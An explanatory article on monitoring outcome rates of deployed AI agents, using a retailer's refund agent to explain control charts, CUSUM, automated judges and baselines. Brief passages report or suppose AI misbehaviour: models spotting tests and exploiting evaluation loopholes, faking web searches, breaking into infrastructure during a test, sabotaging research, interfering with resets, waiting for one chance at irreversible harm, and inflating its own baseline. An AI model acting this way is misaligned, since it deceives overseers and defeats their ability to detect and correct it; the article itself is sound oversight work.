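# Monitoring outcome rates to detect misbehaviour in deployed AI systems

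## Watching rates instead of single decisions

Outcome-rate monitoring is a way to oversee an AI system by counting the results of its decisions rather than judging each one. Someone picks an outcome that matters, such as a complaint, a reversed denial or an injury, works out how often it should occur, and investigates when the actual rate differs. The statistical method comes from factory quality control and is about a century old, but its use on AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than only producing text, is recent.

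Suppose an online retailer has an AI agent that decides 5,000 refund claims a day. Staff later re-examine the claims with fuller records and find that 2.0% of the agent's decisions, about 100 a day, wrongly denied a refund. Each of these denials reads plausibly, because it cites a real clause of the returns policy and the mistake may lie in a fact that was not in the file at the time. If the share rises to 2.4%, 20 more customers are wrongly refused each day, or about 7,300 a year. Even a reviewer who read 50 decisions a day and recognised every wrongful denial among them would find, on average, one a day before the rise and 1.2 a day after it. Nobody would notice that difference, but the rise would be plain in the total for all claims within a week or so.

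The *outcome rate* is the share of an AI system's decisions, in a stated period and population, that are followed by a defined outcome. The choice of denominator matters. If the agent denies 500 claims a day, the same 100 errors make up 2% of its decisions but 20% of its denials. The *baseline* is the rate to expect if the system is behaving as intended, here 2.0%. No one intends wrongful denials, but the retailer knew that the agent would make some and accepted about this many. The retailer is the *operator*, the organisation that runs the AI system and usually holds the data about it.

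A *tripwire* is a rule, fixed in advance, that triggers a defined response when a measured value passes a threshold. The retailer might decide that if the daily rate passes 2.6%, human staff will take over all denials until someone finds the reason. A *false alarm* is an alarm that goes off when the monitored process has not changed. *Detection delay* is the time, or the number of decisions, between a change and the alarm. *Optimal Sequential Surveillance for Finance, Public Health, and Other Areas* (Frisén, 2007) defines the aim of such monitoring as detecting an important change as soon as possible after it happens, which makes delay the natural measure of success. In the refund case, the delay includes the wait for staff to re-examine the claims, because a wrongful denial is counted only once someone recognises it.

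### Chance variation

Even if nothing about the agent changes, the retailer will not see exactly 100 wrongful denials every day. Suppose each decision independently has a 2% chance of being one. The standard deviation of the daily rate, the usual measure of how far it strays from its average, is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{5000}} \approx 0.002,$$

or about 0.2 percentage points, which is ten decisions. On roughly two days in three the rate will fall between 1.8% and 2.2%, and on about nineteen days in twenty between 1.6% and 2.4%.

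A rate of 2.4% on a single Tuesday is weak evidence of a change, because an unchanged agent would reach that figure about one day in forty, or nine times a year. A whole week at 2.4% is much stronger evidence. Over 35,000 decisions the standard deviation shrinks to about 0.075 points, so a rise of 0.4 points is more than five standard deviations, far too large to attribute to chance. Waiting for more data gives more certainty, but if the agent has changed, it wrongly refuses another 20 customers each day. Much of the theory of control charts and sequential tests concerns how to balance certainty against this delay.

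The figure of 0.2 points is also a best case, because real claims arrive in bunches. If a faulty batch of kettles produces 300 similar claims in two days and the agent misjudges them all in the same way, the rate will jump by far more than the formula allows, even though the agent hasn't changed.

### What counts as misbehaviour

The rise to 2.4% could have three different causes. A software update might have left the agent unable to read photographed receipts, which is a malfunction. Or training that rewarded closing cases quickly might have taught the agent that denial closes a case fastest, which its developers did not intend, although nothing is broken in the ordinary sense. Or the retailer might have told the agent to refuse borderline claims to save money. All three count as misbehaviour here, and the rate alone is not enough to determine which one occurred.

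Monitoring outcome rates covers only some of the risks from AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and counts both unreliability and loss of human control as malfunctions. Systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market, are mostly out of scope because they do not appear as a share of any one system's decisions. Rate monitoring does cover harmful use by the operator, but this is awkward to monitor because the operator also holds the figures.

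### How this differs from other checks

The most familiar alternative is to examine interactions one at a time, using human reviewers or classifiers, which are programs that label text as harmful or harmless. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, a 2025 paper by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues at Anthropic, explains why this can fail. A user who asks Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and a single click looks the same in both cases. Computing a violation rate from a classifier's verdicts does not help much, because the classifier judges each click separately and misses the pattern. The researchers instead had a language model summarise each interaction and then summarise the summaries, usually for one user at a time, so that human reviewers could see the pattern.

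That is still a way of reading what the system did. An outcome rate draws on later events, such as a successful appeal or a refund that staff paid after all, so nobody has to spot the fault in the text of the decision. However, it can't reveal kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to count. A count of wrongful denials will find only wrongful denials, whereas the summaries at Anthropic flagged attempts to buy explosive precursors, which the monitor's instructions had not specifically described.

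Where human experts still sign off on an AI system's output, their corrections can be counted. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) proposes that institutions track how often experts override the system in each type of task. A high override rate for one type of task would prompt a review of that type, even if each override alone looked like an ordinary difference of opinion.

Unlike outcome rates, testing before release can reveal a problem before it causes harm. Its weakness is that test conditions differ from deployment. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment, and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Results also depend on the system around the model. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) describes a stress test in which the same scaffold,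 the software built around a model, raised one model to the top of the scale on one measure and left another model unchanged. A good score for the bare model is therefore rather weak evidence about the agent the retailer runs, with its policy documents, payment tools and customers.

For these reasons, several authors want monitoring in addition to testing. In health care, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) compares monitoring to hospitals' routine quality control of imaging equipment. It says monitoring should ideally cover patients' health outcomes as well as a model's output, but concedes that the necessary data often sit in separate organisations. Only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment, according to a review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard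 for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025).

Finally, incident reports record actual harm, but they usually lack a denominator. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) draws on the AI incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, and gives each type of harm as a share of all the harm labels in the records. These shares show which harms are reported most often, but not how many harms occur per million decisions. If both the use of AI and the number of incidents doubled, the shares could stay the same. A newspaper story about one wrongly refused customer may well be the first sign of trouble at the retailer, but the retailer needs the rate of wrong refusals to tell whether the trouble is growing.

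### From factory charts to operating theatres

By about 1920 the Western Electric Company, which made telephone equipment for the Bell System, had learned that repeatedly adjusting a process to correct for departures from the average could make the product more variable. Yet some departures did call for action. According to MacTutor, a history-of-mathematics archive, the company gave Walter Shewhart the problem of working out which ones. A retailer that retrained its AI agent after every day of bad results would be making the same mistake of adjusting too often.

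Shewhart's answer was the control chart, which he sketched in a memorandum dated 16 May 1924, according to *How did Statistical Quality Control Begin?* from NIST, the US standards institute. Hunter reprints the text in *The First Control Chart*. The chart tracked the "percent of defective apparatus of a given type", so the method began with an outcome rate. Wheeler (2024) notes in *A History of the Chart for Individual Values* that engineers would now call it a p-chart, with p for proportion. Its limits usually lie three standard deviations either side of the average, or at about 1.4% and 2.6% for the refund agent.

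Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, illustrated the underlying idea with handwriting. If you write the letter *a* many times, trying to make every one alike, the letters will still vary for more reasons than you could list, but within a range that is recognisably yours. Shewhart called a phenomenon controlled when past experience lets us predict, at least within limits, how it will vary in future. This definition doesn't require good quality, so a factory that reliably produced 10% defective telephones would count as controlled.

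A chart that treats each day separately is slow to catch small, lasting changes, because a rate of 2.4% lies within the daily limits. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published the CUSUM, a cumulative-sum rule that adds up small departures from the baseline until they pass a threshold. Twenty extra wrongful denials mean little on one day, but the CUSUM adds them to the excess from other days.

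Both tools were later used in medicine, but they had been designed for factories, where telephones of one type are nearly identical. Patients differ, so a surgeon who takes on the sickest ones will have more deaths without being any worse at the job. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, accounted for this by estimating the risk of each operation beforehand and comparing the outcome with the estimate. They built such charts for 45 surgeons in Lyon, from records of 10,974 operations, and set the alarms to detect a doubling or a halving of the rate of major adverse events. One surgeon had performed 145 operations in fourteen months. The refund agent makes that many decisions in about 42 minutes if it works around the clock. An AI system with heavy use can therefore produce enough decisions to reveal a rise of one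 fifth, which would be too small to detect realistically in one surgeon's record.

In finance, Yashchin, of IBM, and co-authors showed that a CUSUM could detect in 40 months that an investment manager was doing no better than the market benchmark, and could detect underperformance sooner. People often claim that it takes 40 years to establish whether a manager beats the benchmark. The method was meant to help investors with many managers decide which ones to look at first.

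### Has the system's behaviour changed?

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026), an invited discussion for *The American Statistician*, makes the fullest case for applying this tradition to current AI. Its central claim is that deployment changes the question from "Is this answer good?" to "Has the system's behavior changed?"

A deployed language model answers one query after another, and its answers affect what comes next. Customers who discover which wording wins a refund will use it again, and the operator updates the model or the documents it consults. Xie therefore uses the whole interaction as the unit of record, including the prompt and its context, the response, and any feedback that follows, and treats the series of interactions as one process whose parts depend on each other. So a guarantee about a single answer is not enough. A model may assign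 high confidence to each response while the promised error rate no longer holds across thousands of uses, under conditions that have changed since the last check.

To monitor a system, the analyst scores each completed interaction for some property of interest, estimates how that score behaves in a reference period, and applies a rule that raises an alarm as soon as the accumulated evidence passes a limit chosen to keep false alarms rare. In the refund case, which is about as simple as possible, the score is 1 for a wrongful denial and 0 otherwise. Xie also considers subtler scores, such as how often human users correct the model or the error rate within one group of users. After an alarm, the operator might recalibrate the system, fall back on another one, order an audit, bring in human reviewers or suspend a single feature.

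Xie presents an argument without an experiment, so there are no results on how quickly such alarms would catch a real fault. The case for monitoring change is still strong, because an observer can detect a change without deciding the right answer to every claim. But a change in the rate doesn't necessarily mean there is a fault. After Christmas the retailer will receive more claims for gifts without receipts, and the rate may rise even though the agent treats each kind of claim as before. Dolin and colleagues therefore propose testing separately for a change in the incoming data and for a decline in the system's performance. Some change is desirable in agents that learn as they go. For these agents, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, find that a fixed baseline flags legitimate learning, while a baseline that moves with the data can miss a sufficiently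 slow deterioration.

The reverse case is worse. If the agent had wrongly denied 2.4% of claims from its first day, and the retailer had taken its baseline from the first month, the chart would show a process in control because the rate had not changed. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) covers this case by framing the task as monitoring whether a deployed system violates set constraints on properties such as safety and fairness. A limit of 2.0% on wrongful denials would reveal the problem even if the agent's rate stayed constant, but someone would have to justify that limit on grounds other than the agent's past record.

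## Which misbehaviour shows up in a rate

A limit of 2.0% on wrongful denials means little until the retailer decides what makes a denial wrongful, which claims to include, what to divide by and how long to wait for the result. These choices determine which kinds of misbehaviour can change the rate.

### From behaviour to a number

Monitoring at a maternity ward shows how the choice of cases limits what a rate can detect. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* (Sibanda and Sibanda, 2007) used records from Southmead Hospital in Bristol. The outcome was an Apgar score below 7 five minutes after birth, on a scale from 0 to 10 that rates a newborn's condition. The study included only single babies born alive, head first and after more than 37 weeks, and left out planned caesareans and home births. These rules matched those of an earlier study at the hospital, so the figures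 were comparable, but they excluded about 19% of deliveries, including all twins, so worse care of twins would not have changed the rate.

AI companies face similar choices. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to estimate how often OpenAI's models misbehave. It left out traffic from business customers and, for technical reasons, every conversation with an attached file. A retailer with the same technical limitation would have to leave out every claim with a photographed receipt, and those are the claims a faulty software update might affect.

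The denominator should count opportunities for the harm to occur. In drug safety, *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* distinguishes rates per patient from rates per patient-year, because a patient who takes a drug for ten years has more time to suffer a side effect than one who takes it for a week. The equivalent choice for an AI agent is often between tasks and steps. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in 2% of its tasks, and an update doubles the number of steps per task without changing that 2%. The rate per step will halve, although customers are no better off.

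The time allowed for outcomes to arrive matters because many arrive late. An Apgar score is ready in five minutes, but a customer may take weeks to appeal. If the retailer counts reversals on appeal, and half of them arrive within ten days, then ten-day-old claims will show only half their eventual reversal rate. A chart that mixes old and new claims will therefore seem to show a recent improvement. The retailer can avoid this by waiting 30 days before counting each claim, but a rise of 20 wrongful denials a day will then affect 600 customers before the first complete figures arrive. Comparing ten-day-old claims with earlier claims at the same age is faster, but it works only if customers still take as long to appeal as they did before.

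### Direct outcomes, proxies and automated judges

A reversed decision or an injury is close to the harm itself, so a change in its rate is relatively easy to interpret, but such records are slow and incomplete. Dolin and colleagues note that in health care the true outcome is often delayed, costly to establish or unavailable. A decision is reversed only if someone contests it. If only one in five wrongly refused customers appeals, the retailer will see at most 20 of its 100 daily errors through reversals.

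Complaints and user ratings are proxies, which usually move with the harm but don't measure it directly. They arrive sooner than direct measures, but they also change for unrelated reasons. For example, a more prominent complaint button could double the number of complaints overnight. If the agent learns to write more persuasive refusals, complaints may even fall while wrongful denials rise. A low count is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people would have reported a problem. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city with no reported burglaries, which is much stronger evidence that burglary is rare if 99% of residents answered than if 10% did.

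The third option is an automated judge, usually a language model that grades another AI system's work. It can grade every decision immediately, without waiting for a complaint. But it has access only to the record, so it will miss a wrongful denial if the decisive fact was never recorded. It also makes mistakes about the information it does have.

### How a judge's errors hide a change

Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful decisions that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless decisions that it passes. The rate at which it flags decisions is then

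$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true rate}).$$

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives this relation for the share of answers that a judge marks correct, and the same algebra applies to harm. Suppose the refund agent discloses one customer's details to another in 0.1% of its decisions, and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In a day of 5,000 decisions with 5 disclosures, the judge flags 4.5 of the disclosures on average, along with about 50 of the 4,995 harmless decisions. The observed rate is therefore 1.09%, and more than nine in ten flags are mistaken.

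If the true rate doubles to 0.2%, the observed rate rises only to 1.18%. With a perfect count, the excess would typically reach three standard deviations in about two days. With the judge's flags it would take about 25, even if the decisions were independent. The reason is mostly the false flags. A change in the true rate reaches the observed rate multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a quantity known as Youden's index, which here is 0.89. So the judge passes on most of the change, but the 50 false flags vary by about seven from day to day, and the 4.5 extra true flags are lost in that variation. Better specificity would help far more than better sensitivity:

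| Specificity (sensitivity 90%) | Observed rate when the true rate is 0.1% | Observed rate when the true rate is 0.2% | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.09% | 1.18% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 0.19% | 0.28% | 47% |
| 99.99% | 0.10% | 0.19% | 90% |

High specificity seems achievable for some behaviours. Williams and colleagues tracked "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Their automated graders found it in 35.2 of every 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, compared with a pre-release forecast of 1.7. A grader with 99% specificity would have wrongly flagged about 1,000 of every 100,000 conversations, so theirs must have been much more specific. These figures do not measure how many cases the graders missed.

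An easier remedy is for the retailer's staff to read every decision the judge flags. The judge flags only 55 to 60 decisions a day, and if staff recognise the real disclosures among them, their count will be almost as informative as a perfect one. The reviewer in Section 1, who read 50 randomly chosen decisions, had no chance of noticing a change this small.

Another approach is to correct the figure arithmetically. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which solves the equation above for the true rate:

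$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

The analyst estimates the judge's accuracy from a calibration set, a sample that people have also labelled. This sample must be very large when the harm is rare. The retailer would need about 150,000 harmless decisions with human labels to estimate a specificity of 99% to within 0.05 points, half the size of the doubling in the example. With a small sample, the analyst cannot detect low rates of harm. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports an AI classifier that passed 91 of 94 true negatives, a specificity of 96.8%. The researchers therefore set the corrected estimate to zero whenever the observed rate fell below 3.2%.

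The retailer can detect a change without knowing the judge's error rates, as long as those rates stay constant, but they may not. If specificity slips from 99% to 98.9%, the observed rate will rise to about 1.19%, which looks just like a doubling of true harm. Such a slip is more likely when the agent is updated, because a judge's accuracy can depend on which model's work it is judging. When Fiedler had the model Mistral Large grade answers to biology exam questions, Youden's index was 0.38 for answers from one model and only 0.09 for answers from another. Using one model's calibration for both can make the better model appear worse with high confidence.

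Low sensitivity causes a different failure, in which the rate can stay at zero even when there are faults. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that their company had deployed to take orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In 100 generated conversations, the automated quality gate flagged nothing, while human reviewers found 23 distinct defects. The judge often missed faults that depend on several turns of a conversation, such as confirming an order with milk in it after the customer has mentioned a dairy allergy. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge did note a suspected bug in 125, but the gate failed none of them because only crashes and a few fixed checks could make a conversation fail, regardless of the judge's opinion of its quality.

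No formula can recover the true rate from such a figure. If the judge's sensitivity is zero and its specificity is 100%, the observed rate is zero whatever the true rate is, and the correction formula divides by zero. An operator whose chart stays flat should therefore give the judge some known failures from time to time to check that it detects them.

### Rises that disappear in the total

A serious problem that affects few people can barely change the overall rate, even when that rate is measured perfectly. Suppose 1% of refund claims are in Portuguese, and an update raises the share of wrongful denials among them from 2% to 6%. The overall rate rises by 1% of 4 percentage points, from 2.00% to 2.04%. The retailer would get 714 wrongful denials a week instead of the expected 700, but the weekly count has a standard deviation of about 26 from chance alone. The cumulative excess would take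 roughly seven months to reach three standard deviations.

Counting the 350 Portuguese claims separately would give 21 wrongful denials for the same week instead of the expected 7, a difference of more than five standard deviations. An operator can also dilute a rate on purpose by adding easy cases to the denominator.

Opposite changes in two groups can cancel out and leave the total unchanged. Suppose wrongful denials rise from 2% to 3% among the 1,000 daily claims with photographed receipts, and fall from 2% to 1.75% among the other 4,000. The first group then has 10 more wrongful denials a day and the second has 10 fewer, so the total stays at 100. Good and bad periods can also cancel. Among women at Southmead who had given birth before, Sibanda and Sibanda found low Apgar scores in 8 of the first 811 births of 2005, about 1%, and in only 3 of the next 1,251. The rate for the whole year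 was 0.53%, which looked unremarkable but was still above the expected 0.29%.

Splitting the data also makes the expected rate more accurate where groups differ. First-time mothers at Southmead had a baseline of 0.60%, twice that of the other women, so a single combined rate would have risen whenever first-time mothers made up a larger share of births. But smaller groups take longer to produce evidence. The chart for women who had given birth before would have taken 1,460 births on average to detect a 50% rise in the odds of a low score, or over eight months at the 2005 pace.

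Watching many groups also produces more false alarms. If the retailer watches 100 groups, and each unchanged group has a one-in-forty chance of crossing its threshold in a given week, it should expect two or three false alarms a week. Raising the thresholds reduces them but delays detection in every group. The retailer also has to think of the right groups, and it won't count Portuguese claims separately unless it suspects that language matters or already records it. Dolin and colleagues list identifying the worst-affected subgroup as an open problem, even after a test has established that a model's performance has declined. A sensible compromise is to watch a few groups that are large, vulnerable or likely to be affected by an update, and to search more widely when there is another sign of trouble.

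### When nothing has gone wrong yet

The count of serious harms is often zero, but that does not show that the system is safe. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave surgeons the same warning and recommended the rule of three. If a harmful outcome has not occurred in *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*, for *n* above 30.

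The rule follows from a short calculation. If each decision independently has a probability *p* of causing the harm, the chance of no harm in *n* decisions is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A safety study of the painkiller methoxyflurane planned to follow 1,250 patients. If none had liver trouble, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000, because any higher rate would produce at least one case in more than 95% of studies that size.

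Under this rule, a period with no events is compatible with an average of up to three events per period of the same length. If the refund agent handles 5,000 claims in a day without disclosing anyone's bank details, it could still average up to three disclosures a day. After a year without a disclosure, the limit is three a year.

The limit of 3/*n* assumes that every event would have been detected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises that when a study reports no harm, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied and for how long. If only one disclosure in ten leads to a complaint, a record with no complaints gives a limit of 30/*n*.

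*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to the rule of three itself. It argues that a deliberately cautious upper limit can lead to poor decisions later, and that analysts should combine the data with whatever else they know. After 300 clean decisions by a new agent, the rule gives a limit of 1%, or 50 disclosures a day. If a nearly identical agent has run for a year without a disclosure, few people would take that limit seriously, and a retailer that acted on it might switch off a good system. The argument is persuasive for small updates to a familiar system. But when an agent has new abilities, its predecessors' record may be a poor guide, and the rule of three is useful because it does not rely on that record.

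### When the first event is the disaster

A rate is useful for monitoring harms that can happen several times before they become intolerable, but some acts can be intolerable the first time. *PosteriorBench* (2026) cites a case in which OpenAI models broke into the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while undergoing a cybersecurity test. If such an act destroyed something irreplaceable, an alarm after the first one would be too late.

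Suppose an agent has a one-in-10-million chance of causing a catastrophe in each decision. At 5,000 decisions a day, the chance of a catastrophe within a year is about 17%, which most people would find unacceptable. Yet by the rule of three, the operator would need 30 million decisions without a catastrophe, or more than 16 years of operation, to show that the rate is no higher than one in 10 million. Testing before release has the same problem, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge: a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million.

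Researchers can estimate the probabilities of some rare events without waiting for them to happen. They generate situations in which the failure is more likely, then correct the estimate to account for this. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) tests such a method on twelve models, estimating how often they would consume extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimates varied substantially with the assumed mix of prompts. Their accuracy therefore depends on correctly guessing what users will ask, and a new kind of use could invalidate them.

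The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a general account of where averages are enough. In Christiano's essay *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), the stakes are low when no handful of decisions can do much harm, so that only average behaviour over long periods matters. The essay concerns training, but its reasoning carries over to monitoring. Let ρ be the most damage that any one decision can do, and let *k* be the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on new data. The total damage possible before a correction is then about ρ*k*, and the setting is low-stakes if this is small compared with everything at stake. Over *T* decisions, the goal is for the system's total shortfall, compared with an aligned one, to grow no faster than

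$$\rho k \sqrt{T},$$

up to a constant factor. The shortfall per decision then shrinks towards zero as *T* grows.

For an operator who relies on outcome rates, *k* includes the detection delay. If a refund decision can do at most $200 of damage and the retailer takes a week to notice and repair a fault, an agent that got all 35,000 decisions in that week wrong could do at most $7 million of damage. If the agent could also change the bank account that all refunds go to, a single decision might cost more than that. The stakes therefore depend on the agent's permissions as well as on the model, and restricting those permissions can make rate monitoring adequate where it otherwise would not be.

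Christiano concedes that low stakes do not guarantee safety, because the world might deteriorate through thousands of small steps that nobody understands. Rate monitoring would help only if someone were counting an outcome that the deterioration affected.

A second difficulty is that an average ignores how errors combine. An error rate of 1% is much more dangerous if the errors work towards one goal than if they are scattered at random. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. They argue that a low error rate is sufficient if sabotage requires more bad actions than the agent can take in one session. If 1% of an agent's 1,000 actions per session are bad, it takes about 10 bad actions, which is harmless if sabotage requires 100, but over ten sessions it reaches that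 number. The proposal therefore resets the agent's data centre between sessions, but they point out that an agent might interfere with the reset, or that separate copies might coordinate because they are the same underlying system.

Christiano's definition of "low-stakes" also compares the harm from a single decision with the total good or harm the system does. A health insurer's AI could wrongly deny one patient an urgent operation, and the patient could die, without noticeably affecting the system's average. The setting might still be low-stakes by this definition, since one death is small compared with the total. People who think every such death must be prevented will not accept a good average as enough.

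The most serious limitation concerns very capable systems. Buhl and colleagues expect that the low-stakes assumption will probably fail for the most dangerous of them. Operators could then no longer safely correct errors as they arose, and a system might behave well until it had an opportunity to do irreversible damage. An operator can get some warning by counting lesser events, such as blocked attempts to change bank details. This works if disasters usually follow failed attempts, as they might with a careless agent. It would not work for a system that waits for one good opportunity, because that system would make no failed attempts.

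## The baseline: what the rate should have been

An alarm compares the observed rate with the baseline, which is the rate that would have occurred if the system had behaved as intended. Nobody can observe the baseline, so the retailer has to estimate it, and an error in the estimate looks the same on the chart as a change in the agent. If this month's claims are harder and the true baseline has risen to 2.4%, a properly working agent may set off an alarm. If claims are easier and the baseline has fallen to 1.6%, the agent could raise the rate by a quarter and still show its usual 2.0%.

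Vaccine safety researchers also need a baseline, because they want to know whether an illness is more common after vaccination than it would have been without it. *Current Approaches to Vaccine Safety Using Observational Data* explains that they must compare vaccinated people with unvaccinated people, or with periods when the same people were unvaccinated. For an AI system, the operator can use the system's past record, a group of cases that someone else handles at the same time, a prediction for each case, or a limit set by policy.

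### Four sources of a baseline

Past data are the easiest source of a baseline. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations. One team expected about 5% of its model's predictions to be positive and based its alerts on that figure. If the rate jumped to 20%, the team would know that something was wrong with either the model or the population, but not which.

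A past baseline also misleads when record-keeping changes. Suppose the agent's true rate of wrongful denials is 2.5% and staff recognise 80% of them, so the recorded rate is 2.0%. If better files let staff recognise 96%, the recorded rate will rise to 2.4% even though the agent has not changed.

A concurrent comparison group avoids this problem, because a change in the season or in the files affects both groups. The retailer could send a random 5% of claims to human staff or to an earlier version of the agent. One financial technology company in the focus groups does something similar with what it calls control traffic, for which the model makes predictions that nobody acts on. The assignment must be random, because if staff take the claims that look difficult, their error rate will be a poor guide to what the agent's should be.

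The main drawback is imprecision. Five per cent of claims is 1,750 a week, with about 35 wrongful denials if staff err at the old rate of 2.0%. Chance alone gives that weekly rate a standard deviation of about 0.33 percentage points, so a rise of 0.4 points in the agent's rate would take six to seven weeks to reach three standard deviations. An even split would shorten this to about nine days, but staff would have to handle half of all claims. Some operators cannot withhold the system at all. Leest and colleagues heard from teams in banking and industrial technology that regulation or business risk ruled this out, and *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) notes ethical and regulatory obstacles to leaving a group of patients untreated.

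A case-mix prediction estimates the chance of the outcome for each decision and adds these up, as Cordier and colleagues did for surgeons. Suppose the agent wrongly denies 1.5% of claims with a receipt and 4% of claims without one. If one claim in five lacks a receipt, the expected rate is 2.0%. If that share doubles after Christmas, the expected rate rises to 2.5%, and 125 wrongful denials a day would not justify an alarm.

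This adjustment works only for differences that someone has recorded. It can also go wrong if the prediction uses information that the agent controls. Suppose the agent labels some claims as suspected fraud, and wrongful denials have been more common among claims with that label. If the agent starts applying the label too freely, it will raise its own expected rate, and the adjustment will hide part of any increase in wrongful denials.

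A policy limit, such as the 2.0% in Section 1, tests whether the harm is tolerable rather than whether the system has changed. It would set off an alarm after Christmas even if the agent had not changed. The retailer may still want that alarm, because more customers are being wrongly refused. In a month when only one claim in ten lacks a receipt, the expected rate is 1.75%, so the agent could get worse and raise the rate by a seventh without breaching the limit.

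Comparing a system with humans doesn't settle what the limit should be. Waymo (2020), which develops self-driving cars, observed that many people want such cars to be at least as safe as a human driver, but that it is very hard to say exactly what this means or how to measure it. Human drivers vary widely, and a licence test covers only basic skills in normal driving. The company chose the behaviour of a nominal safe driver as its benchmark and adapted it to the conditions its cars operate in.

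### A test with known answers

Operators rarely learn how often a baseline misleads them, because they don't know which alarms were right. Vaccine researchers found a way to measure this using outcomes that a vaccine could not plausibly cause, such as a bruised toe.

Schuemie, Arshad and colleagues (2022), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Using Routinely Collected Healthcare Data*, examined 156,467 vaccinations against H1N1 influenza in a US database of health records. They expected 3.4 cases of bruised toes in the four weeks after vaccination, based on the rate a year earlier. They found 14, about four times as many and far past the threshold for an alarm. The ratio was only 1.07 when they compared those four weeks with other periods in the same people's records. The excess came from differences between vaccinated people and the general population, not from the vaccine. Vaccinated people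 were perhaps more likely to see a doctor and have a minor injury recorded.

In *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2021) repeated this kind of test on a large scale. They used data on vaccines against H1N1, seasonal influenza, shingles and human papillomavirus (HPV) from four US databases, three of insurance claims and one of health records. For each vaccine they took the expected rates from the general population in the same months of the previous year.

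Three clinical experts helped select 93 outcomes with no plausible link to any of the vaccines. The researchers then simulated harm by adding artificial cases to these outcomes, so that the true rate after vaccination was 1.5, 2 or 4 times the normal rate. The statistical test was set to allow a 5% false alarm rate, so a sound method would flag about 5% of the unrelated outcomes and most of the simulated harms.

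The simplest comparison missed at most 10% of the simulated harms. But the share of unrelated outcomes it wrongly flagged ranged from 30% for the HPV vaccine in one database to 100% for both influenza vaccines in another. Adjusting for age and sex helped in some cases, but 12 of 13 analyses still flagged at least 40% of the unrelated outcomes.

The researchers also measured the past rate only in the weeks after a visit to a doctor, because a vaccinated person has just had contact with the health system. For the H1N1 vaccine, this cut the false-alarm rate from 100% to 50% in one database but raised it from 50% to 80% in another. Combining both adjustments worked better, and lowered the false-alarm rate for the HPV vaccine from 70% to 30% in one database. Across all versions, historical comparison missed 0% to 20% of the simulated harms and wrongly flagged 20% to 100% of the unrelated outcomes.

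The low miss rate is less impressive than it looks, because overestimating nearly every risk leads a method to catch most real ones as well as raise false alarms. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the bias would be the same for a real harm as for an unrelated outcome, which may not be true.

A concurrent comparison group did not solve the problem either. Schuemie and colleagues compared vaccinated people with unvaccinated people from the same months. The vaccine looked too safe when the comparison date for the unvaccinated person was the day of a doctor's appointment, and tended to look too dangerous when the date was random. The bias remained even after they adjusted for every variable in the data, so the records were probably missing something important. Comparing people with themselves at other times was much less biased.

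An operator of an AI system has an advantage over these researchers because it can assign cases at random. It can also give the same claim to the current agent and to an earlier version, and act on only one of the answers, so that differences between customers cancel out. This second method works for outcomes that staff can judge from the decision itself, such as a wrongful denial, but not for complaints or appeals, because customers can't react to a decision that the retailer never sent.

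### Correcting the baseline with negative controls

The 93 unrelated outcomes are *negative controls*, outcomes that the thing under study does not affect. They can be used both to expose a biased comparison and to correct it. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (Schuemie, Bu and colleagues, 2023) explains the correction method, called empirical calibration.

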